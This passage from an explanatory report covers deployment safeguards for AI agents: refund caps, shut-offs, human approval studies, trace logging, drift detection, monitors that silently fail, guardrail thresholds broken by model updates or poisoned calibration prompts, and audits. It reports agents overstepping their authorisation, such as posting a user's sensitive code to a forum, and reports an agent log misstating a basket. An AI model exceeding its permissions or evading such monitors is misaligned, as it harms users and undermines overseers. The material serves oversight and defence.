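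Some shut-offs are automatic. The six agencies recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a working example in the company's coding agent, where an automated check blocks risky actions. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The airline could similarly suspend the refund tool whenever the number of refunds in ten minutes reaches three times the usual.

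Australia's government standard for agents, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, covers kill switches, rollback and restoring the last known safe state. Staff can restore an earlier version of the assistant quickly, but recovering money from hundreds of passengers is much harder. The airline could hold each refund for an hour before paying it, so that shutting off the assistant also cancels any refunds still waiting. A fault that lasts four hours would then cost 30,000 euros instead of 40,000, and one that lasts five minutes would cost nothing. Card refunds often take days to arrive, so few passengers would notice the extra hour.

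### Testing the limits

The airline can test the limits in its code without involving the model. Staff send requests straight to a test copy of the refund tool: one for 201 euros, one that would be the 51st in an hour, and one for another passenger's booking. Such code gives the same answer every time, so one correct refusal is much stronger evidence than it would be from a language model.

An agent can do wrong things within its permission limits, so its behaviour also needs testing. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, suggests giving a test agent one narrow task, such as summarising a contract in a particular folder. Testers put invented records, called canaries, in nearby locations that the user can open but did not include in the task. They then add ambiguous instructions, misleading file names and a request that tempts the agent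 to go beyond the task. The canaries are harmless and easy to recognise, so if one appears in the trace, the agent has strayed. The agent passes if it asks for approval before going outside its task.

For the airline, a test passenger could write "please sort out the refunds for my family's trip". The passenger's sister has a separate, invented booking under the same surname, with a unique code in its notes. The assistant passes if it asks which booking the passenger means, or explains that the sister must make her own request. It fails if it opens the sister's booking, even if it pays nothing and never mentions the code. The scoring rules in *AgentAbstain* (2026) similarly count pointing out an ambiguity in the instructions as holding back, but don't count silently choosing one meaning.

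Agents often exceed their instructions in tests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had done so. In one case, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The best combination, with GPT-5.6 Sol, overstepped in 10.5%, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. The test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so these figures measure how often agents overstep when no code stops them.

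Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%), so an airline that tests only with attacks would miss much of the problem. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Zhang and colleagues did not randomly assign which agents consulted the user, so differences between tasks may explain part of that gap.

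The airline can't find out whether its assistant will ask permission before acting just by questioning the assistant. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask for permission less often than they judge they should when questioned about the same situations. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked for clarification when a task's constraints were unclear. It advises users to state in advance which data an agent may read, what it may do and which changes need approval, though it did not test that advice. Clearer instructions may reduce overstepping, but the code still has to enforce the limits.

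### How well people catch errors

Refunds above the cap go to a member of staff. Most applications in the Singapore pilot also had a human in the loop, but experiments from 2026 suggest this safeguard is much weaker than it looks.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent requests each, half of which were unsafe. They split the volunteers into four groups, who saw different amounts of information.

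| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

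More information helped, but the gap between the log and the summary could be due to chance. Suppose 1,000 refunds a month exceed the airline's cap and 40 of them are wrong. At the rates in the table, staff who saw only a short description would approve 22 of the wrong refunds and refuse 80 of the right ones. With the summary, they would approve about 10 wrong ones but refuse 136 right ones. The airline should therefore check each refusal again before telling the passenger.

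Yan had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and spent about eight seconds on each decision. In a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the person supervising, and people blocked 53.9%.

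The remaining participants wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 97 of 245 such actions, or 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the software asked, they usually approved the action. Yan added late recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random. The result still suggests that the airline should forbid outright whatever its assistant never needs to do. The six agencies likewise want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval.

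People can miss errors while feeling sure of their work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not catch, and the instructions had warned that these checks covered only the basics. The programmers found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught 12 of 24 faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure doesn't keep people alert for long.

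Anthropic ran the largest experiment. Its research vendor had 1,053 paid testers decide whether to approve a coding agent's commands, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

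Anthropic was justifying its decision to make the automated check the default, and its testers' own projects were not at risk. Anthropic also gave no figure for how often the check blocks harmless commands. But the airline's staff would probably be more like these testers than like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, because they too would see long runs of good requests with an occasional bad one.

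### Why approval becomes a formality

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. The fall from 17% to 5% over a session is better evidence of carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

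Poor approval prompts add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the agent acted without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some users had turned approval off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

A better display doesn't necessarily fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier study, a participant ordering a pizza believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket when there were two. The airline's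 approval screen should therefore take the amount, the booking and the fare rule from the airline's own records, not from the assistant's account of them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that approvers also lose the skill to judge the work once they stop doing it themselves. It recommends training, rotating staff and adding deliberate pauses, but it is a position paper and does not test these remedies. At the airline, people who approve refunds could also handle some refund requests from start to finish.

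Approvers may also do better if they can change an action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a feature of Amazon's agent platform that returns control to a person, who can change the details before the action goes ahead. With a similar feature, an approver at the airline could correct a wrong amount without refusing the passenger.

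The airline can test its approvers as Anthropic did, by planting a few wrong refunds in the queue and cancelling any that staff approve. Telling staff what they missed may help them catch more. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 28% of hidden faults in their first three tasks and, after seeing their results, 51% in the next three, although practice may explain some of the gain.

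An organisation can also send staff fewer approval requests. Suppose that raising the cap on refunds made without approval from 200 to 300 euros cuts the number staff must review from 1,000 a month to 400. The maximum loss rises by half, to about 1,250 euros if the tool stops within five minutes or 60,000 euros if it takes four hours. The higher cap is therefore reasonable only if the shut-off is fast.

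## Monitoring after release

A refund cap and a fast shut-off limit the harm from a fault once someone notices it, but many faults trigger no alert. A polite reply that gives the wrong refund deadline looks like any other, and the passenger may not discover the mistake for months. To catch and correct such errors, the airline has to record what its assistant does, choose which records to read, watch for changes over time, investigate what it finds, fix the cause, and report it to others who might have the same problem.

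### What a trace holds

A copy of the chat shows what the passenger read but not why the assistant wrote it. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) analyses retail customer-service records in which each trace contains the customer's and agent's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results. The airline also needs the passages the search found, the versions of the model and fare document in use, every filter's score and decision, and the name of any employee who approved a refund.

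With these details, staff who find a wrong deadline can tell whether the search returned last year's rules or the model misread this year's. They can also find every other conversation that used the same passage and write to those passengers before they miss a refund.

The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers of agents also log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. These logs can help an investigator, but a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Tool calls and their results are therefore better evidence.

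The same report warns that logs are a target for attackers, because they contain what users typed and what the agent sent to its tools. The airline's logs would include booking details and perhaps death certificates. The airline should store them where the assistant's account can't read or delete them, and mask card numbers before saving anything.

Deciding how long to keep traces is harder, because European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, yet some complaints arrive late. An airline that deletes every trace after 30 days can't check a claim about a 90-day deadline. It could delete the full text after, say, six months and keep a short record of the rule applied, the amount and the decision for longer.

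### Choosing which conversations to read

Suppose that 10 of the month's 100,000 conversations contain a serious error, and that staff have time to read 1,000, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. If they pick the 1,000 at random, each error has a 1% chance of being included, so the chance of finding at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. For a 95% chance, staff would have to read about 26,000 conversations, which would take 1,300 hours.

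A flagging tool can pick out suspicious conversations instead. If its 1,000 flags include 60% of the errors, reviewers would see six of the ten in the same 50 hours of reading. The other 994 flags are false alarms, so to keep the reading within 50 hours, the tool must wrongly flag fewer than one in 100 sound conversations. The LLM judge in the pre-release example wrongly failed 5% of good replies, and at that rate it would produce about 5,000 flags.

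Ordinary code can do some of the flagging, for example by comparing each refund with the fare rule. It is also useful to flag passengers who ask the same question three times or phone the call centre within a day. But Jake Moffatt had no reason to doubt Air Canada's chatbot during the conversation, so checking for signs of annoyance would not have caught his case.

Real flagging tools may do much worse than the airline's imagined one, whose flagged items have 60 times the error rate of a random sample. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system in which two AI agents extract data from clinical trials and a reviewer checks doubtful items, mainly those on which the agents disagree. The reviewer's queue held 15.6% of the items and 40% of the errors, so its error rate was about two and a half times that of a random sample. Correcting those errors raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, whereas reviewing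 the same number of items at random would have raised it to 93.0%. No tool could have reached a ratio of 60 in *EviSearch*, because about 8% of all items were wrong, but the airline should still measure its tool before relying on it.

To do that, someone has to look at conversations the tool didn't flag. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They struggled to collect the 100 confirmed violations they wanted, and their estimates of the share the tool caught had wide margins of error. The airline would find this even harder because, as with the messages its filters miss, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably contain none of the four missed errors.

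Each conversation in such a sample represents 99, so the estimate would be 99 missed errors if the sample contained one error and zero if it contained none. Both estimates would be misleading. This weighting works well for common faults. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a company's system for checking the quality of online content, uses it to estimate how many bad items the system passes automatically.

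The airline can plant test cases for rare faults, as it does for its filters. If staff add 30 invented conversations with serious errors and the tool flags 18, its recall is about 60%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 42% to 75%. The airline should still read a small random sample every month, because a flagging tool finds only the kinds of error its makers thought of.

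### Drift and silent change

An assistant can get worse even if no one at the airline changes it. Engineers use the word "drift" for changes in the data a system receives, or in what counts as a right answer, that make earlier test results out of date.

Passengers can cause drift by asking different questions. In the pre-release example, the assistant's failure rate was zero on airport facilities, 2% on baggage and 10% on refunds, or 1.6% across the usual mix of conversations. If a storm cancels dozens of flights, refund questions might rise from 10% to 40% of conversations while baggage questions fall from 30% to 20%. The overall failure rate would then be 0.2 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.4%, even though the assistant answers each kind of question as well as before. The airline can distinguish this change in questions from a fault in the assistant by tracking failures separately for each topic.

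New documents can also cause faults. If the marketing department adds a page about a seasonal sale, the search may start to return the sale's refund terms for questions about ordinary tickets. The provider may also update the model without notice, so the airline should run a fixed set of test questions through the assistant every night, as well as after its own changes.

Counts of routine events can reveal a change before anyone has judged any replies. If the assistant pays about 300 refunds a day, random variation alone would leave nearly every daily count between about 250 and 350. A control chart plots each day's count against such limits, and staff investigate any count outside them. Weekends and holidays add variation, so the airline should set the limits from its own past data. It should also take the counts from the payment system, because the Singapore companion report says that drift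 detection must not rely on the agent's own reporting.

An alarm does not always mean that a system is causing harm. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026), a review of AI agents that analyse tissue samples, warns that even a large change in a system's inputs may not affect its performance. An alarm is a reason to read some of that day's conversations, but seldom to switch off the assistant.

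### Checks that stay switched on but stop working

A filter can inspect only what the surrounding software passes to it. Many deployers build that software on a framework, a package of ready-made code that connects a model to its tools and filters. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, October 2026) confirmed 18 cases in which a framework kept running normally while a safety check missed the evidence it needed, or detected a problem but had no effect.

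In one case, a filter in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails correctly detected a forbidden text pattern in the model's output, but the framework let the text through because no code blocked output that the filter flagged. After the developers added that code, the framework blocked the same text.

Liao confirmed each case by running the software from just before and just after a public fix. Liao gave both versions the same harmless marker, such as an invented password, placed only on the route the fix changed. Liao then tested whether the marker reached the safety check and, where the check controlled an action, whether the software acted on it. The cases fall into four groups.

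| What went wrong | What it could look like at the airline | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence moved to a place the check didn't read | A refund request sits inside another tool call, and the check reads only the outer one | 5 |
| The check's result didn't reach the code that acts on it | The filter detects a card number, but the passenger still sees it | 5 |
| Two records of one event disagreed, and the check read the wrong one | The chat text says "checking your booking" while the tool call pays a refund | 4 |
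| The software accepted a new kind of input that the check didn't cover | The filter reads typed messages but not uploaded photographs | 4 |

Fourteen of the 18 cases reached a point where the software should have enforced a rule. In five, it let through content that the fixed version blocked or rewrote. In three, it let an agent carry on when the agent should have paused or taken a different route, which at the airline could mean paying a refund without the required approval. In the other six, a configured limit, rule or enforcement step didn't take effect. The cases came from 11 groups of projects, and three were from Promptfoo, the attack-testing tool.

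Ordinary tests don't reliably catch these faults. Liao examined five of the cases more closely, and the software's normal functional tests passed in all of them. In two, even confirming that the filter had detected the marker didn't reveal the fault, because the failure came after detection.

The 18 cases don't show how common such failures are, because Liao searched for fixes that suggested them. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no confirmed case, and a later search through 300 recent proposals has so far added one. Liao also didn't establish that any of the checks had worked before it failed. All 18 faults have public fixes, so a deployer with up-to-date software shouldn't meet them, but later updates may bring others. After each update, the airline can test every route (typed text, an uploaded letter, a photograph, a reply that appears word by word) with an invented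 card number and confirm that the application masks or blocks it each time.

Even when a check receives all its evidence, it can also fail because its threshold is out of date. In November, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* reported tests of a detector that looks for harmful prompts by reading a language model's internal signals. The researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with a newer or further-trained version, without changing the detector or threshold, and measured the errors again. They made 18 comparisons across 16 public updates.

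After one model update, the false-block rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, the largest increase. At the airline, that would mean wrongly blocking about 15,100 harmless conversations a month instead of about 1,000. After another update, from one version of a Mistral model to the next, the share of harmful prompts the detector caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

The usual measure of a detector, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons. If every prompt's score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. A test based on ranking flagged about 2% of the damaged detectors in the first set of experiments. A test that re-scored stored harmless prompts and estimated the new false-block rate flagged 92%, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the undamaged ones.

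The updates a deployer is likely to meet did less damage. The false-block rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, but most of those replaced a raw model with one trained to follow instructions, which few companies would do to a live product. The other nine were mostly updates to models that already followed instructions. The rate doubled in two of them and fell by more than half in one. The researchers caution that the two sets also differed in how the models read the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain the gap. The airline couldn't build this detector on a model whose internal signals the provider keeps private, but a filter that uses scores from a hosted model probably has a similar weakness.

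Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-block rate back to about 1% in all nine of the first comparisons and required no new labelling. It didn't always restore detection, though. After the update that caused the largest rise in false blocks, the detector caught 35% of harmful prompts with its new threshold, down from 40% before the update.

The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. If there are 1,000 prompts and the detector is set to flag 1% of them, the threshold sits at about the tenth-highest score. An attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set can therefore raise the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. In the experiments, a detector re-set with the tampered prompts caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

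The airline could notice either kind of failure from the number of blocks. If 100 of its monthly conversations are harmful, the lenient detector's blocks would fall from about 1,070 to about 90. A manager might welcome that as a drop in false alarms, so the control chart needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

### What hospitals have found

Hospitals have the most developed monitoring, partly because they can compare a tool's prediction with what happened to the patient. They also have reason to distrust results from elsewhere. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) notes that outside evaluations of a widely adopted tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, found that it performed poorly in routine use.

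Kopanitsa followed four AI tools in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Each tool made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The study measured ranking, as in the detector experiments, and calibration, which is how well predicted risks match real ones. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means predictions are too extreme, usually with high risks overstated and low ones understated.

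| Tool | Ranking: before release, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before release, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis support | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

For the first two tools, ranking hardly changed in the first six months, but calibration had already worsened. A hospital that tracked only the ranking score would have noticed the problem late. Staff act on risk thresholds, so wrong risk estimates change which patients cross them. The scan-based tool, by contrast, had the largest loss in ranking of the four.

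Calibration worsened most when more of a tool's inputs were missing, for example because a laboratory result was still pending when the tool ran. Late data was similarly associated with worse calibration in three of the four tools, while changes in patients' demographics had only a weak link. These are associations in one organisation, and Kopanitsa didn't measure whether any patient came to harm.

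Missing data is still a useful warning because it is visible immediately, whereas the true outcome took one to three days to arrive for the deterioration tool and two to eight weeks for the diagnosis tool. The airline may likewise learn of a wrong deadline only when a passenger's claim fails months later, but in the meantime it can count how often the search finds no relevant passage.

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has published a rare account of the daily work of monitoring. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe 17 imaging tools that the clinic built and that run more than 10,000 times a week. Before a full release, volunteer radiologists test each tool in their normal work on the clinic's own scans. After release, software sends daily alerts about technical failures, staff check usage and data trends weekly, and a committee requires a full review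 every year.

The team found several faults from simple counts. Weekly runs of a tool that maps nerve pathways in the brain dropped to zero because scanner staff had changed the description attached to a series of images, and the routing software no longer recognised them. The team ran the tool on request until it had corrected the routing rules. Runs of a prostate tool also dropped to zero after a change in the hospital's computer systems. The team retired that tool because another model already did the same job.

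A third investigation took much longer. A tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and each failure report looked unique. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median time per case rose from 19 minutes to 44. The team didn't see until the annual review that most failures came from a new type of CT scanner. It then traced the failures to very large images or very thin slices, which the new scanners often produced and the tool couldn't handle. The team stopped sending the tool such images and began developing a new model.

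Before the clinic stepped up its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves. Cook and colleagues describe usage and technical faults but give no measure of whether monitoring reduced harm to patients. They also built the tools, so they could change the routing and retrain the models, which hospitals that buy their tools often can't do.

Most hospitals do not seem to monitor their AI tools continuously. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review, cites a national survey in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored AI tools after introducing them in 2024, but most of those did not check continuously for drift. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) found few recent reports of monitoring in real operation.

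Monitoring becomes more important when no person sees the output. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers letting AI clear chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. It suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal, because people report so few problems with medical devices that waiting for reports of harm probably wouldn't be enough. An airline assistant that answers without staff also needs people to check a random sample of its answers.

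### Reporting incidents, and what the counts leave out

After fixing a fault, the airline could report it to help others avoid it. Two public collections gather such reports. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles, and covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event.

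Both incident databases depend mainly on what journalists notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' official filings, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. A passenger who loses 600 dollars because of a wrong fare rule and doesn't publicise it is also unlikely to appear in either database.

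*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to test how well media-based counts follow events. California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles they drive. The paper compares those records with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month.

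The two series hardly moved together, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The researchers also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Reports reached the database an average of 170 days after the event, but shifting the dates by up to six months did little to improve the match. Part of the mismatch is unsurprising, because the state counts minor bumps and the database mostly collects newsworthy events. A rise or fall in the database is therefore a poor guide to how often the cars crash.

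Even a complete count would give no rate without a measure of use. An airline with four complaints from 100,000 conversations has a lower complaint rate than a rival with two complaints from 10,000, whose rate is five times as high. Reporting habits matter too. If only one passenger in 50 complains about a wrong answer, the four complaints stand for about 200 wrong answers. In general:

true rate = reported incidents / (share of incidents reported × amount of use)

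For most kinds of AI, outsiders don't know how much it is used or what share of incidents is reported. For self-driving cars, California's mileage records provide a measure of use. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of incidents in the database stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though this could be due to chance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, tries to compare an index of incidents with AI use more broadly. It acknowledges that public attention increases the number of reports, and that incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

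The airline is in a better position because it knows how many conversations its assistant handles and can estimate the share of errors its reviewers miss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect much fuller data on their own systems than public databases contain, but outsiders learn nothing from records that stay private. The Singapore report suggests shared reporting systems and compares them to competing aircraft makers pooling accident data. An older proposal, SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, calls for a clear way for deployers to report faults to developers, and for an emergency response team to collect reports of failures across organisations.

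If an update to the provider's model breaks the airline's filter, it may break other customers' filters too, so the airline should tell the provider first. Its report should include the dates, the versions involved and a trace with personal details removed. It should also give the number of conversations in which the fault could have occurred, so that the provider can compare the fault's rate across customers.

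## Outside audits, certificates and legal duties

The airline now has test results, filter settings, approval records and traces, but its own staff produced nearly all of them. A corporate travel buyer, an insurer or a regulator may want an outside check. The airline could show them a certificate for the way it manages AI, a report from a firm that tested the assistant, or an auditor's opinion on specific claims about the assistant.

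### Certificates, test reports and audited claims

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs its AI. A certification body checks that these exist and that staff follow them. At the airline, it might ask who assessed the refund tool's risks, who updates the fare documents and what happens after a complaint. The airline could pass while its assistant was giving out a wrong deadline, as long as the airline had a working procedure for finding and correcting such errors.

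In *Audits, not essays*, Voica, head of corporate affairs at the video company Synthesia, explains why the company got this certificate in 2024. This is an interested party's account. Voica says the certificate significantly sped up purchasing by corporate customers, who used to spend months questioning the company's lawyers and security staff, but gives no figures. Voica also writes that the outside auditor "tests the result", which overstates what a management-system audit does. In 2022, state actors used Synthesia's product to make disinformation videos that its moderation missed. The company responded by banning news-like and political videos from non-enterprise accounts and letting the US standards agency NIST attack its safeguards. Those steps dealt with the misuse directly, which a certificate can't do.

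A technical test by an outside firm, like those in Singapore's pilot, examines the assistant itself. It can show how often the assistant answered a set of refund questions incorrectly in a particular week. It doesn't cover risks outside the agreed scope, changes made after the test, or whether anyone at the airline reads the alarms.

In the third kind of check, the airline makes specific claims and an auditor decides whether the evidence supports them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the developers of the most capable models, but it would work for a deployer too. Suppose the airline claims that its assistant can't refund more than 200 euros without approval. An auditor can read the refund tool's code, send it a request for 201 euros and check the payment records, perhaps in a day.

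A claim about error rates takes far longer to check. The auditor would have to read about 2,600 of the month's 10,000 refund conversations, chosen at random, and find no errors to be 95% confident in a claim by the airline that fewer than one in 1,000 ends in a wrong decision. At three minutes each, that would take 130 hours. The airline therefore has a practical reason, as well as a safety reason, to put its most important limits in code.

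An auditor who checks only the company's claims will miss anything the company left out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria as well, and to make their findings conditional, so that a finding lapses when its conditions no longer hold. For example, an opinion on the airline's assistant might lapse when the provider replaces the model.

| | What it examines | What it leaves out |
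|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and whether staff follow them | How often the assistant is wrong |
| Outside technical test | The assistant's behaviour on chosen questions or attacks, on a given date | Later changes, untested risks, how the airline responds to faults |
| Audit of claims | Whether evidence supports each statement the airline makes | Anything the airline didn't claim, unless the auditor can widen the scope |

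### An assurance framework and its first trials

Some assessors look at both the management and the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a public four-part method for doing this.

The first is a responsibility matrix. It lists six groups of people (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) against the stages of a project, from deciding what problem to solve to monitoring the finished system. "Deployers" here means the staff who pilot and install the system, not the whole organisation. Filling it in for the airline might reveal that nobody is responsible for removing old fare rules.

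An interview protocol then supplies questions for each group. The assessor might ask a manager why the assistant needs to issue refunds at all, and ask call-centre staff what they do when a passenger disputes its answer. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

The maturity matrix turns this material into grades, giving each topic one for process and one for outcome on a scale of "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" and "industry-leading". For the topic of how well a system fits an organisation's work, for example, the process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if the old way of working is better on every relevant measure. All the topics carry equal weight, which seems wrong for the airline, where a missing refund limit matters much more than a thin business case.

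Finally, a report template gives the whole system one of four grades and recommends improvements. The lowest is for inadequate access, so a company that withholds its records can't get a vaguely favourable report. The other three range from falling short of basic expectations to meeting best practice.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's tool for labelling business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. The researchers interviewed four people and learned that managers had pushed for the project mainly to show that they were doing something with AI. The project team had not consulted the intended users enough, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The researchers revised the method after this trial.

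The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One of the seven people interviewed, a user, wanted concrete information about the tool's effect on people seeking housing but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, so some knowledge had been lost. The researchers concluded that outside checks may be most valuable early, when a bad idea is still easy to drop.

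These trials tested only half of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, and they interviewed nobody from the affected communities. They also applied their own method, so the trials can't establish whether a different assessor would give the same grades. They acknowledge that properly testing effectiveness would require following organisations over time and comparing those that use the method with those that don't.

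Six experts in auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation and gave their opinions. Most found the method sound and easy to learn, but one thought it too high-level and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. Three suggested changes for companies that use someone else's model, such as adding a role for "integrators" or skipping some stages. The airline would need such changes, because it never trained a model. One corporate lawyer could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. The researchers recruited the experts through their own professional contacts, and none had used the method. The accounting firm PwC, which sells AI assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

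### Who checks the auditors

A company usually chooses and pays its own assessor, so the assessor has a reason to please it. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that a firm may assess controls it helped to design, or accept a scope so narrow that a favourable report misleads readers. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do this work would probably bring it business. Desai is still right about conflicts of interest, and the airline can avoid one by not letting the firm that built its filters certify them.

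In established fields, an accreditation body checks the firms that issue certificates. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* reported in September 2025 that UKAS, the national accreditation body, was piloting accreditation for firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, so a buyer should ask who accredited the certifier and for which standard.

The roadmap values the British AI assurance market at 1.01 billion pounds in 2024 but describes the quality of what firms sell as "currently unclear". None of the existing certifications of people's skills in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Assessors also struggle to get information from the companies they assess.

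The government considered certifying assessors' processes and accrediting more assurance firms, but decided the market wasn't ready and chose to build a profession first. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes a consortium that includes UKAS and the British Standards Institution and has an initial term of one year. Its tasks are to produce a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information assessors need. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), work on all of these was under way by September 2026, but there was still no professional body to set and uphold standards. TechUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry advisory group.

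Growth forecasts for this market deserve little weight because they differ widely. The BCS announcement repeats the government's estimate of 18.8 billion pounds by 2035, nearly 19 times the 2024 figure, but also quotes a techUK director who thinks the market could grow six-fold over the next decade.

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The proposal covers audits of frontier AI developers, so it would probably not apply to a firm that tests an airline's chatbot.

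### Insurance and exclusions

Insurers also have a reason to check the AI used by the organisations they cover. TechUK reports that insurers are factoring assurance into their coverage decisions. Its *DSIT’s AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* adds that purchasing departments are beginning to write AI governance into contracts. TechUK gives no figures, and its members include companies that sell assurance.

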